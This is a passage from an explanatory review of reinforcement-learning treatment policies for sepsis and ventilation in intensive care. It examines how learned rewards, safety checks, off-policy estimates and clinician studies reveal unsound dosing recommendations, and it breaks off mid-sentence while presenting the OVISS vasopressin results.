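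Agreement with the policy learned from notes was more strongly associated with faster recovery than agreement with any other policy. Its association with survival was about as strong as that of the best rival policy. The researchers then retrained the policies in Amsterdam and repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients there. The associations with recovery were weaker, but the policy learned from notes again had the strongest.

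These are associations. They don't show that patients would recover faster if doctors followed the policy, and Tan and colleagues make no such claim.

The random policy's results are a reason for caution. Random doses reflect no medical knowledge, yet patients whose treatment differed more from them spent more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner. The dose scale may explain this. A patient who receives none of a drug (level 0 out of 4) is on average two levels away from a random dose, while a patient at level 2 is 1.2 levels away. Patients who needed no drugs were therefore far from the random policy, and they tended to recover well. They would also be close to any policy that recommends little treatment for milder cases, as the policy learned from notes does. Some of the advantage of the policy learned from notes may come from this alone. In Amsterdam, distance from random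 doses was associated with higher odds of death (×1.27), as was distance from the learned policies.

The comparison of discharge destinations also favoured the notes-based reward, because the language model was told in its instructions that going home generally reflects good recovery, while the rival rewards did not include discharge destination.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and learned the reward again. The new reward had almost no correlation with any outcome, so the summaries do contain information about how patients fared. This is a weaker finding than showing that the reward leads to better doses.

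### Preferences about ventilator settings

A team from South Korea and the United States included intensivists' preferences in VentPilot, an offline reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings. They developed it on the records of 3,002 adults and published the results in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had more days free of the ventilator. The difference was 5.0 days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 days among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. A separate fitted Q-evaluation also scored VentPilot higher than the doctors.

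Nobody had assigned these patients to treatment guided by VentPilot, so the extra days are also only an association. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic and whose own group works on such methods, warns that agreement with the algorithm may be more common in patients who were easier to manage. The comparison also can't show how much the intensivists' preferences contributed, which would require testing VentPilot against the same system without them.

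### Offering several treatments instead of one

A designer who doesn't trust any learned reward can put clinicians' judgement after the algorithm instead. A *set-valued* policy lists every treatment whose expected return is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\{\,a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \zeta\,\}$$

An ordinary policy has to recommend a low dose of vasopressor in the state where the AI Clinician's estimates favoured it over no treatment by only 0.18 points. A policy that tolerated differences of up to 2 points, or about one survivor per hundred patients, would list both options. The doctor could then choose between them based on things the reward ignores, such as a history of irregular heartbeat or the patient's own wishes.

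This assumes that the estimates are accurate to within the tolerance. The doctor gets a choice only when the algorithm rates options as nearly equal. In the earlier hypothetical state where confounding made withholding treatment look far better than giving it, withholding would be the only option on the list, even though the algorithm was badly wrong. A designer can widen the tolerance where data are scarce, much as Liu and colleagues' algorithm ruled out only treatments that were clearly worse. That protects against chance errors but not against confounding.

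Small tolerances also add up. If a doctor chose the worst treatment on the list at each of 14 steps, and each choice lost 2 points, the total loss could reach 28 points, equivalent to 14 fewer survivors per hundred patients. To prevent this, the designer can calculate each treatment's value assuming the doctor will make the worst permitted choice at every later step. This usually shortens the lists.

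Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, reverse the roles by using doctors' habits to supply candidate treatments and an algorithm to choose among them. They trained a small language model to predict doctors' doses from a written list of a patient's readings. At each step, the system draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities for the 25 possible treatments. A separate network, trained on survival alone, discards candidates on which its two internal estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none, and picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated value. Another language model writes an explanation only after the choice, so persuasive wording can't influence the dose, but the explanation isn't the reason for the choice either.

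Drawing eight candidates gives the value network a lot of influence. Suppose the network scores one treatment highest, the two internal estimates agree, and the language model gives that treatment a probability of 10%. The chance that it appears among the eight draws, and so is recommended, is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. A treatment with a probability of 1% would still be recommended about 8% of the time. The system therefore rarely recommends treatments that doctors almost never give, but it can recommend a treatment more often than not even when only a minority of doctors would give it.

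On 500 MIMIC patients, with survival worth 1 and death −1, a doubly robust estimate gave the system 0.881 and the doctors 0.667. Those stays averaged about ten steps, so 0.881 implies that roughly 2% of patients would die, compared with 15.2% in the records. The 2% figure is no more believable than the AI Clinician's implied mortality. The estimate's effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the weight. Fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't use those weights, gave the system a smaller lead, 0.685 against 0.567. In a second hospital, in Beijing, where the system chose only the vasopressor dose, its lead was 0.058, with an uncertainty range of −0.043 to 0.172.

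The estimated gain did not come from the language model. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary numerical network trained to imitate doctors, fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.711. Their more useful contribution is a way to calculate the exact probability that a system built on a language model will recommend each dose. Off-policy evaluation needs those probabilities, and a model that writes its advice as free text does not provide them.

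### Would the reward repeat doctors' mistakes?

Pei and colleagues observe that imitating doctors reproduces practice instead of improving on it. A reward learned from doctors could indirectly have the same effect. If most doctors are wrong about fluid, a policy trained to satisfy them may be wrong too, which would leave little reason to learn a policy.

People can often judge a result without knowing how to achieve it. A doctor who habitually gives too much fluid can still see that a patient who went home fared better than one who left on dialysis. Suppose 80% of patients in some state receive a large volume of fluid, and 50% of them recover well. The other 20% receive a small volume, and 60% of them recover well. Inverse reinforcement learning would treat the popularity of the large volume as evidence in its favour. A reward based on how patients fared would favour the small volume, provided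 that the two groups were equally ill, so the policy would differ from most doctors' practice while being judged by a standard they accept.

This reply works only if the judge scores the outcome and ignores the treatment. Tan and colleagues asked their language model about the quality of the whole treatment course, and described a top-scoring case as one in which management was "timely and effective". A summary that praises prompt, generous fluids could therefore get a higher score for the same recovery. Suppose patients given a large volume would average 4.0 on outcome alone, and those given a small volume 4.2. If a quarter of the large-volume group gained an extra point for prompt treatment, that group's average would rise to 4.25, and the large volume would score higher. The close agreement between the model and the three clinicians can't rule this out, because they may all share the same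 bias about fluids. Scoring the summaries again with every mention of treatment removed would show how much those mentions affect the scores.

The record given to the judge also has to include the outcome that matters. A discharge summary ends when the patient leaves, so someone who goes home and dies a week later may still score 5. The AI Clinician's reward, which is based on 90-day survival, would count that death.

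Even if clinicians judged outcomes perfectly, their judgement would only define the algorithm's goal. The algorithm would still have to learn from the records which doses achieve that goal, and confounding by severity could cause it to learn the wrong doses.

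## Which checks reveal unsound recommendations before a policy is used?

A policy's estimated value may not reveal that its doses are wrong, so a team has to examine the recommendations directly. Researchers have published several ways to do this with stored records or a simulation, before any doctor sees the advice. Plotting the recommended doses takes the least work and shows where to look more closely.

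### Plotting doses against severity

The team takes patients whose records were not used in training and sorts their time steps into bands by SOFA score, then by MAP and by lactate. In each band, it compares the policy's recommended doses with the doctors' doses. It should plot how often each gives no drug as well as the average dose, because different dosing patterns can have the same average. For example, if doctors give patients with SOFA scores above 15 an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, a policy that withholds the drug from 30% of them and gives the rest 0.43 has the same average.

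Comparisons of this kind exposed the policies that undertreated the sickest patients, and they can also expose overtreatment of patients who are fairly well. In their reconstruction of the AI Clinician, Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. Doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of those states. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the range. These 100 states contain about a quarter of all steps in the training data.

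Counting doses without sorting patients by severity reveals much less. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors gave neither drug about 25% of the time and that every learned policy chose this less often. The policies therefore treated more patients, but the totals don't show whether those patients needed treatment.

A plot of the policy's doses and the doctors' doses can show where they differ, but not which dose is right. It also can't reveal an error that the policy shares with most doctors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found wide variation in the doses that doctors prescribed for the same simulated patient. Showing the range of doctors' doses as well as the average makes it easier to tell an unusual recommendation from an ordinary one.

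### Reading the patient's notes

In *trajectory inspection*, clinicians compare what happened to a patient with what the model predicts under the learned policy. Ji and colleagues looked for states in which the policy recommended much more treatment than doctors usually gave, and for patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones. They expected these surprising cases to help them find faults in the model.

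One of the selected states occurred 632 times in the training data. Its typical readings were mostly normal, with a slightly raised white-cell count. The doctors' most common choice was 30 mL of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

The researchers then read the notes of a woman who had been in this state. She was recovering from coronary bypass surgery, and scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs about 12 hours into her stay. By 20 hours, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments. The policy would have restarted them, risking more fluid in her lungs. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

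The simulation of her treatment was also implausible. In two of five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed after the dose, whereas her real blood pressure had risen soon after an earlier dose.

The policy's preference came from very few cases. All six patients who had received the recommended treatment survived, while 13 of the 161 who had received the most common one died. If both groups had the same 8% risk of death, all six would survive about 60% of the time.

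The second patient had died, but all five simulations predicted that he would be alive at 90 days. His notes showed advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, which no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have cured, but the model had no information about the tumour.

Ji and colleagues used two patients to decide what to measure across the whole dataset, not as proof of a general fault. This led them to the simulated patients who left intensive care while still on vasopressors.

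The results of case review depend on which cases the team selects. A search for unusually aggressive treatment will miss a policy that withholds treatment, so the team should also search for unusually low doses. Reviewers may judge an algorithm's advice too harshly if they know which advice came from it and how the patient fared. Reviewers can also miss a dose that is slightly wrong for thousands of patients but never looks strange.

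### Finding the records behind an estimate

Clinicians can also review the records that contribute most to a policy's estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimate would change without each record. If $\hat V$ is the full estimate and $\hat V_{-j}$ is the estimate without record $j$, the record's relative influence is:

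$$\frac{|\hat V_{-j} - \hat V|}{|\hat V|}$$

In the main examples, each record is one time step, and any step with an influence above 5% is flagged. A clinician then judges whether the patient's response was typical. A flagged step needs no review if it leads to a condition in which no patient received the treatment the policy recommends, because the records can't support an estimate there.

The researchers tried this on 346 intensive-care patients who had low blood pressure but not necessarily sepsis. The policy recommended the treatment doctors had most often given to similar patients. The method flagged six of the 6,863 steps.

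One flagged step had an influence of 29%. The patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) appeared to fall sharply, yet nobody treated it. An intensive-care doctor noted that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless brief dip. When the researchers replaced it with the previous normal value of 80, the step no longer had high influence. In another flagged step, the doctor suspected that the recorded time of a fluid treatment was wrong. Moving the treatment one step earlier also removed the high influence.

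Correcting only the influential records can itself bias the result, because the team picks them for their effect on it. It would be safer to turn the doctor's judgement into a rule, such as ignoring a single low reading between normal ones, and apply it to every patient.

The method can also miss errors that several records share. If two similar patients have the same faulty reading, removing one may change little because the other still supports the estimate. Confounding can affect thousands of records without making any single record influential.

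A low effective sample size is an earlier warning sign. Rhee suggests it should be at least 10% of the sample. In the 2018 sepsis evaluation by Gottesman's team, it was below 1%.

### Counting dangerous decisions

A safety team can also write down in advance what the policy must not do. Researchers at Imperial College London, where the AI Clinician originated, did this with safety engineers at the University of York. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, one of the engineers, had pointed out that no fixed rules stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions.

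Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four such decisions, covering too much and too little of each drug. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The table shows how often each situation arose in MIMIC and how often clinicians then made the dangerous decision:

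| Situation | Dangerous decision | Times it arose | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| MAP of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, CVP of 15 or more | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

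The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer of these decisions than clinicians in three of the situations. In the third row of the table, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then deducted 30 points from the reward for each dangerous decision and retrained the policy. Across 984,269 decision points, the totals were:

| Source of the decisions | Dangerous decisions | Compared with clinicians |
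|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | About 6% fewer |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The retrained policy also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because the penalties discouraged leaving low pressure untreated.

If survival and death are 200 points apart, as in the original AI Clinician, a 30-point penalty is large, equivalent to a 15-percentage-point difference in the chance of survival. But the retrained policy still made nearly 19,000 dangerous decisions, because a penalty discourages a treatment without forbidding it. A team that is certain a decision is dangerous could remove it from the policy's options.

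However, some of these decisions may not have been dangerous. Doctors left very low pressure almost untreated in 54% of cases. The York article compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall, but competent drivers don't make that mistake nearly so often. The untreated patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some readings may also have been wrong, like the one the intensive-care doctor rejected in 2020. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes aim for high pressure deliberately, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages. All of this makes the policy look better against clinicians than it should.

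The value estimates reported by Festor and colleagues can't show how much the safety penalties reduced the policy's performance, because they imply death rates that aren't believable. On the original scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half the patients died, and the policy's value of 99.5 before the penalties would mean that almost none did. Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, since the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90.

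Once a team has trained a policy to avoid a list of dangers, a lower count of those dangers is little evidence that it avoids others. The four rules also miss milder errors, such as leaving a MAP of 58 untreated. Keeping some rules out of training would give a fairer test.

Later researchers have built such limits into the learning method. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al.) combines limits on patients' measurements with a requirement to stay close to the recorded data. It reports 78% lower estimated mortality than under clinicians' decisions. Given the results of the dosing trials, most of that gain is probably estimation error, so the figure is not evidence that the limits made treatment safer.

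### Changing one measurement

A policy that avoids listed dangers may still adjust treatment in the wrong direction as a patient's condition changes. A team can test for this by changing one of a patient's readings, leaving the others alone and seeing how the recommended dose changes. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao call their version of this test a Counterfactual Clinical Audit in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. Ren presented the paper at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026.

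Two neural networks trained on MIMIC were tested. The first, MedDT, learned to predict doctors' doses from earlier readings, earlier doses and the patient's eventual outcome. The second, HCT-RL, was trained with a combination of imitating doctors and conservative Q-learning, and did not receive the earlier doses.

In the main test, Ren and Liao replaced a patient's lactate over the previous 24 hours with a fixed value, using 15 values from well below average to far above it. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment, by about 10% in total. MedDT reduced treatment by about 15%, then partly raised it again at the highest lactate levels. The paper's abstract describes MedDT's change as a reduction in vasopressors, but the test measured a combination of fluid and vasopressor, so it doesn't show how much each changed.

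In another test, they lowered MAP in steps, first alone and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three worsened. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. On patients from the newer MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened than when only MAP fell.

MedDT would have looked better than HCT-RL on the usual scores. Its predictions were much closer to doctors' doses, and its fitted Q-evaluation value was 65.3, against 63.4 for HCT-RL.

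Ren and Liao also added random noise to creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, assuming creatinine shouldn't affect the dose. MedDT's doses changed nearly three times as much as HCT-RL's. This is the least convincing of their tests, because a doctor might reasonably give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### Copied end-of-life care

Ren and Liao think MedDT reduced treatment because it had copied the care of dying patients. Doctors may stop these patients' vasopressors even though lactate is high, and a network trained to imitate doctors can wrongly learn to stop vasopressors in response to high lactate.

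A network can recommend less of the drug as lactate rises even if doctors give more of it to sicker patients they are still trying to save. Suppose that at moderate lactate, 95 of 100 patients receive 0.35 µg/kg/min and doctors have stopped the drug in the other five. At very high lactate, 60 receive 0.50 µg/kg/min and doctors have stopped it in the other 40. The average dose across all 100 patients falls from 0.33 to 0.30. A network that predicts this average therefore lowers the dose, although it should raise it for the patients still receiving full treatment.

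This explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao had no labels showing which patients were receiving end-of-life care. Their test may also have contributed to the result, because they raised lactate but left the earlier doses unchanged, which created patients with severe readings and little previous treatment. Doctors may have had reasons to treat such patients lightly, and MedDT could have learned that pattern. To test the end-of-life explanation, researchers could identify end-of-life decisions from the notes, remove those patients and retrain the network. If the explanation is right, most of the reduction should disappear.

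A survival reward makes a policy less likely to copy the withdrawal of treatment, because the deaths that follow count against withdrawal. But it can still penalize doses that had little to do with a death. In Ji and colleagues' review, a man with lung cancer moved to comfort care 12 days after his record ended, and his death gave every dose in the record a bad result.

An unsafe policy can also pass the audit. One that gave every patient five times too much vasopressor would pass if the dose rose with lactate. And because the results are averages over all patients, a steady overall increase in dose could hide reductions for some.

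### Exact answers about a simplified patient

*Formal verification* calculates the probability of an event from a model instead of estimating it from a sample of simulated patients. For a fixed policy, the probability $P(s)$ of surviving from state $s$ satisfies:

$$P(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s',s,\pi(s))\,P(s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the recommended treatment and $T$ is the model's table of probabilities. $P$ is 1 in the survival state and 0 in the death state. To find the probability of surviving without ever having a high SOFA score, the program also sets $P$ to 0 in every high-SOFA state. Suppose 70% of patients go straight to survival, 10% die and 20% move to a high-SOFA state, and half of those survive. Then 80% survive overall, but only 70% survive without severe organ failure.

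Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this method to ICU-Sepsis, the test problem that Choudhary and colleagues built from the AI Clinician's model. COOL-MC is a program that labels states by their medical readings and calculates such probabilities. Over all possible policies, it found these limits:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
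|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without a high SOFA score | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| High SOFA score and high lactate at the same time | 20.5% | 41.5% |

"High" here means the top quarter of values. Gross concludes that treatment decisions matter substantially, but this holds only within the model. A difference of 24 percentage points in survival is far larger than the dosing trials would suggest. The best and worst policies also use the estimates in the table most inflated or deflated by chance, which exaggerates the gap between them.

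Gross then trained a neural network to copy the model's best policy and continued its training with a program that replaced any inferior choice. The network reached the maximum survival of 87.5%. COOL-MC showed that 54% of its patients would at some point receive the highest level of fluid without a vasopressor, and about 10% would receive the highest level of both.

The network's choices depended mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. This was the most important input in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced survival more than removing any other input. Gross suspects the network learned to adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network had to tell apart only about 716 fixed sets of readings, so a simpler explanation may be that the previous fluid dose was a convenient way to distinguish them. In either case, its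 advice could fail for a real patient whose earlier treatment was unusual.

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark has a serious weakness as a safety test because it replaces the effect of any treatment that was too rare in a given state with the average effect of the more common ones. A dangerous dose that doctors almost never gave therefore looks no worse than the average common treatment. This helps explain why random doses achieve 78% survival, the same as the simulated clinicians. Choudhary and colleagues intended the benchmark for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

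Verification would be more useful for finding out what a policy does than for predicting which patients survive. Gross suggests calculating how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, but does not report a result. The calculation would be exact for the model and would identify the states in which the policy withholds the drug. Only medical evidence could show whether withholding it in those states is harmful.

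### Restricting recommendations before scoring

A team can also use clinical rules to limit what a policy may recommend before calculating the policy's value. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) did this for ventilator settings in 1,118 admissions of patients with covid-19. Their policies chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. A recommendation could move only one level up or down from the current setting, and another rule limited when a policy could recommend stopping ventilation.

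The researchers trained 69,120 models and tested each with and without the restriction, which gave 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 scored well enough to continue. Only 56% of those 17,182 still scored well when the researchers tested them with other rewards, which gave more or less weight to short-term lung function relative to outcomes such as death and length of stay.

This second test is useful because a policy that looks good only when lung function has one particular weight is a poor candidate. But all the scores came from the same patients, so bias from confounding could persist under every reward. Only about 335 admissions were set aside for testing, so some of the many policies must also have scored well by luck.

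The researchers also found that one of the best models gave unusually low values to a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, for no apparent medical reason. The scores had not revealed this problem, which the researchers considered enough to disqualify the model from clinical use.

Restricting a policy before scoring it ensures that the score applies to the version a hospital would use. However, the restriction can prevent a sudden change that a patient needs, and Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can exclude the best treatment. They used one-hour steps. With the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and five dose levels, a limit of one level per step would mean that a patient who collapsed while receiving no vasopressor could not get the highest level until the fourth recommendation, 12 hours after the first. A rule for sepsis would need an exception for falling blood pressure.

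### One recommendation through all the checks

The dose recommended for the bypass patient, 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, shows how differently the checks can judge the same advice. Ji and colleagues found it by reading her notes. The other results below follow from the rules of each check, using the AI Clinician's dose levels:

| Check | Would it expose the dose? | Reason |
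|---|---|---|
| Plotting doses | Probably, if the plot shows separate states | An average over all patients with normal readings could hide it |
| Reading the notes | Yes | She was recovering and had signs of fluid in her lungs |
| Counting dangerous decisions | No | The fluid comes to 212 mL per hour, below the limit of 240, and the vasopressor is far below 0.65 |
| Changing one measurement | Not reliably | The dose could rise correctly as pressure falls and still be too high at normal pressure |
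| Verifying the policy on ICU-Sepsis | No, if the benchmark treats her state in the same way | Six cases are too few, so common treatments would replace it |
| Restricting changes | It would block the dose at first | Fluid would jump three levels and the vasopressor two |

The restriction would only delay the dose, since the policy could raise both treatments one level at a time. Removing influential records might also expose the unsound recommendation, but only if those six patients affected the estimate enough. Only the notes provide a medical reason to reject the recommendation, but a team can't read every patient's notes, so the other methods are most useful for choosing which ones to read.

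### When the flagged advice is better

Checks based on guidelines or usual practice can also reject an improvement. Suppose that in 2018 a learned policy had left a 75-year-old's MAP at 61 mmHg without raising the vasopressor dose. This is within the 60–65 target that the 2026 guideline suggests for patients of that age. But in 2018, a plot of the policy's doses against doctors' doses would have shown that the policy treated less, and a rule against leaving MAP below 65 untreated would have marked the decision as dangerous. Retraining with a penalty for breaking that rule would then have removed the decision from the policy.

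The problem is worst where doctors disagree. *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that a single blood-pressure target is inappropriate in sepsis and notes that the balance between fluid and vasopressors is still disputed. Festor and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting their low-pressure threshold at 55, well below the targets under debate. Fixed penalties are easiest to defend at such extremes. In the disputed range, a team should treat a conflict with guidance as a reason to investigate.

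For the bypass patient, the team finds only six earlier cases and a clear medical objection, so it should reject the dose. For the 75-year-old, the team might find thousands of similar patients who did well at lower blood pressure, and reviewers might see no reason to give more of the drug. This evidence would not be conclusive, because doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure mainly in healthier patients, but it would justify a randomised trial of the lower target. With an automatic penalty, no one would have considered that trial.

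## What have tests with clinicians and patients shown?

Good results on old records don't guarantee good results in a hospital. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* cites an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse in practice. Researchers can test a learned sepsis policy in several ways before routine use:

| Test | What happens | What it can show |
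|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | Doctors treat invented or past patients and see the policy's advice | Whether advice changes prescriptions, and whether doctors catch bad advice |
| Silent running | The policy runs on current patients' data, hidden from the doctors treating them | Whether the data arrive correctly and in time, and how the advice compares with today's care |
| Visible advice | Doctors see advice about real patients and may reject it | Whether they use it, and whether it fits their work |
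| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or hospitals get the advice | Whether patients do better |

Only a randomised trial removes confounding by severity, because the patient's condition no longer influences who gets the advice. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. By that standard, vasopressor dosing needs strong evidence, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a learned policy for fluids or vasopressors in sepsis. Most of what researchers know about how doctors use such advice comes from simulated cases.

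### How far advice moves a prescription

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each. The doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor under four conditions: no help, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a list of the readings that most influenced it.

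With the suggestion alone, prescriptions differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 mL of fluid per hour (360 mL over four hours) and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. With an explanation added, the average differences were almost the same, at 85 mL per hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min.

The advice probably changed doses by less than 90 mL. The researchers counted differences in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some difference even if everyone ignored the advice. Seeing other doctors' doses was associated with a difference of 70 mL, which was not statistically significant.

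Prescriptions also varied more between doctors when the suggested dose was higher than the dose doctors usually chose without advice, and less when it was lower. A policy that often recommends extra vasopressor, as the AI Clinician does, could therefore make practice less consistent.

Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Several doctors said the listed readings made no physiological sense. That may be a fair criticism of the policy, but the algorithm could also have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about.

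### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

The same Imperial College group tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors examined mannequins, read charts and spoke to a nurse played by a researcher. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the study did not measure how often the AI Clinician makes unsafe recommendations. They told the doctors that the tool had done well on past records but nobody had tested it prospectively.

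Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors prescribed before and after seeing the advice, then said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have rejected the dose. That leaves about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations that nobody stopped or questioned. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for the machine's dose, and two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

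Doctors can refuse advice and still let it affect their own prescription. The researchers measured this with a standard formula:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who plans 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, sees a recommendation of 0.90 and then prescribes 0.18 has an influence score of only 0.1, but has nearly doubled the dose. Vasopressor prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose on a real ward.

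The figure would probably be lower than 83% in practice. The researchers chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this could inflate the result. The doctors also had no time pressure, and a third of the advice was unsafe. If only one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they caught. They might also check less carefully if they rarely saw an error. A milder mistake, such as the extra fluid and vasopressor recommended for the recovering bypass patient, would be harder to notice than the doses in this study.

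Doctors' caution can also block improvements. A policy that is better than usual practice will sometimes recommend doses that look wrong, and the doctor can't easily tell these from harmful ones. The paper calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

The explanations helped little. The screen showed how the recommended dose compared with alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important readings and the three most influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The study was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations.

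### One recommendation or several?

Advice can also be wrong without being obviously dangerous. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians and the system whose advice was worse than unaided doctors' choices in complex cases. The system does not use reinforcement learning, but it recommends the same kinds of treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice and withheld the advice in one case:

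| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format was significantly better than no advice, although a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. A list of options to consider, which resembles what a set-valued policy offers, produced almost the same result as no advice, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

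Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often seemed to move partway towards it, for instance by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. Some said the advice had made them reconsider the case.

But they also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. If the benefit came from thinking again, a prompt to reconsider the case might work as well as a treatment algorithm. The experiment had no group that received only such a prompt, so it can't separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of the advice.

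### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, addresses a much narrower question than the AI Clinician. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels, and doctors usually add it when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the learned rule either recommends starting vasopressin or does not.

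The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The algorithm received each patient's baseline characteristics and 14 hourly features, including lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, lists the rewards. The last column applies the earlier conversion, using the 20-point penalty for death:

| Event | Points | Worth as many points as |
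|---|---|---|
| Death | −20 | – |
| Each hour survived | +1 | 5 survivors per 100 |
| Lactate lower within six hours | +1 | 5 survivors per 100 |
| MAP rises to 65 or more within four hours | +1 | 5 survivors per 100 |
| SOFA score lower within six hours | +3 | 15 survivors per 100 |
| Norepinephrine dose lower within four hours | +1 | 5 survivors per 100 |

Small hourly rewards can therefore add up to more than the penalty for death. As The Bottom Line points out, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24 points, and so does one who dies after 44 hours, once the 20-point penalty for death is subtracted ($44 - 20 = 24$). With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly more, about 22.8 against 21.4. The records also stop once a patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, so a quick recovery ends the hourly bonus early.

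The rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors gave it to. These are the results from 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals, with medians for the four measurements at the start of vasopressin:

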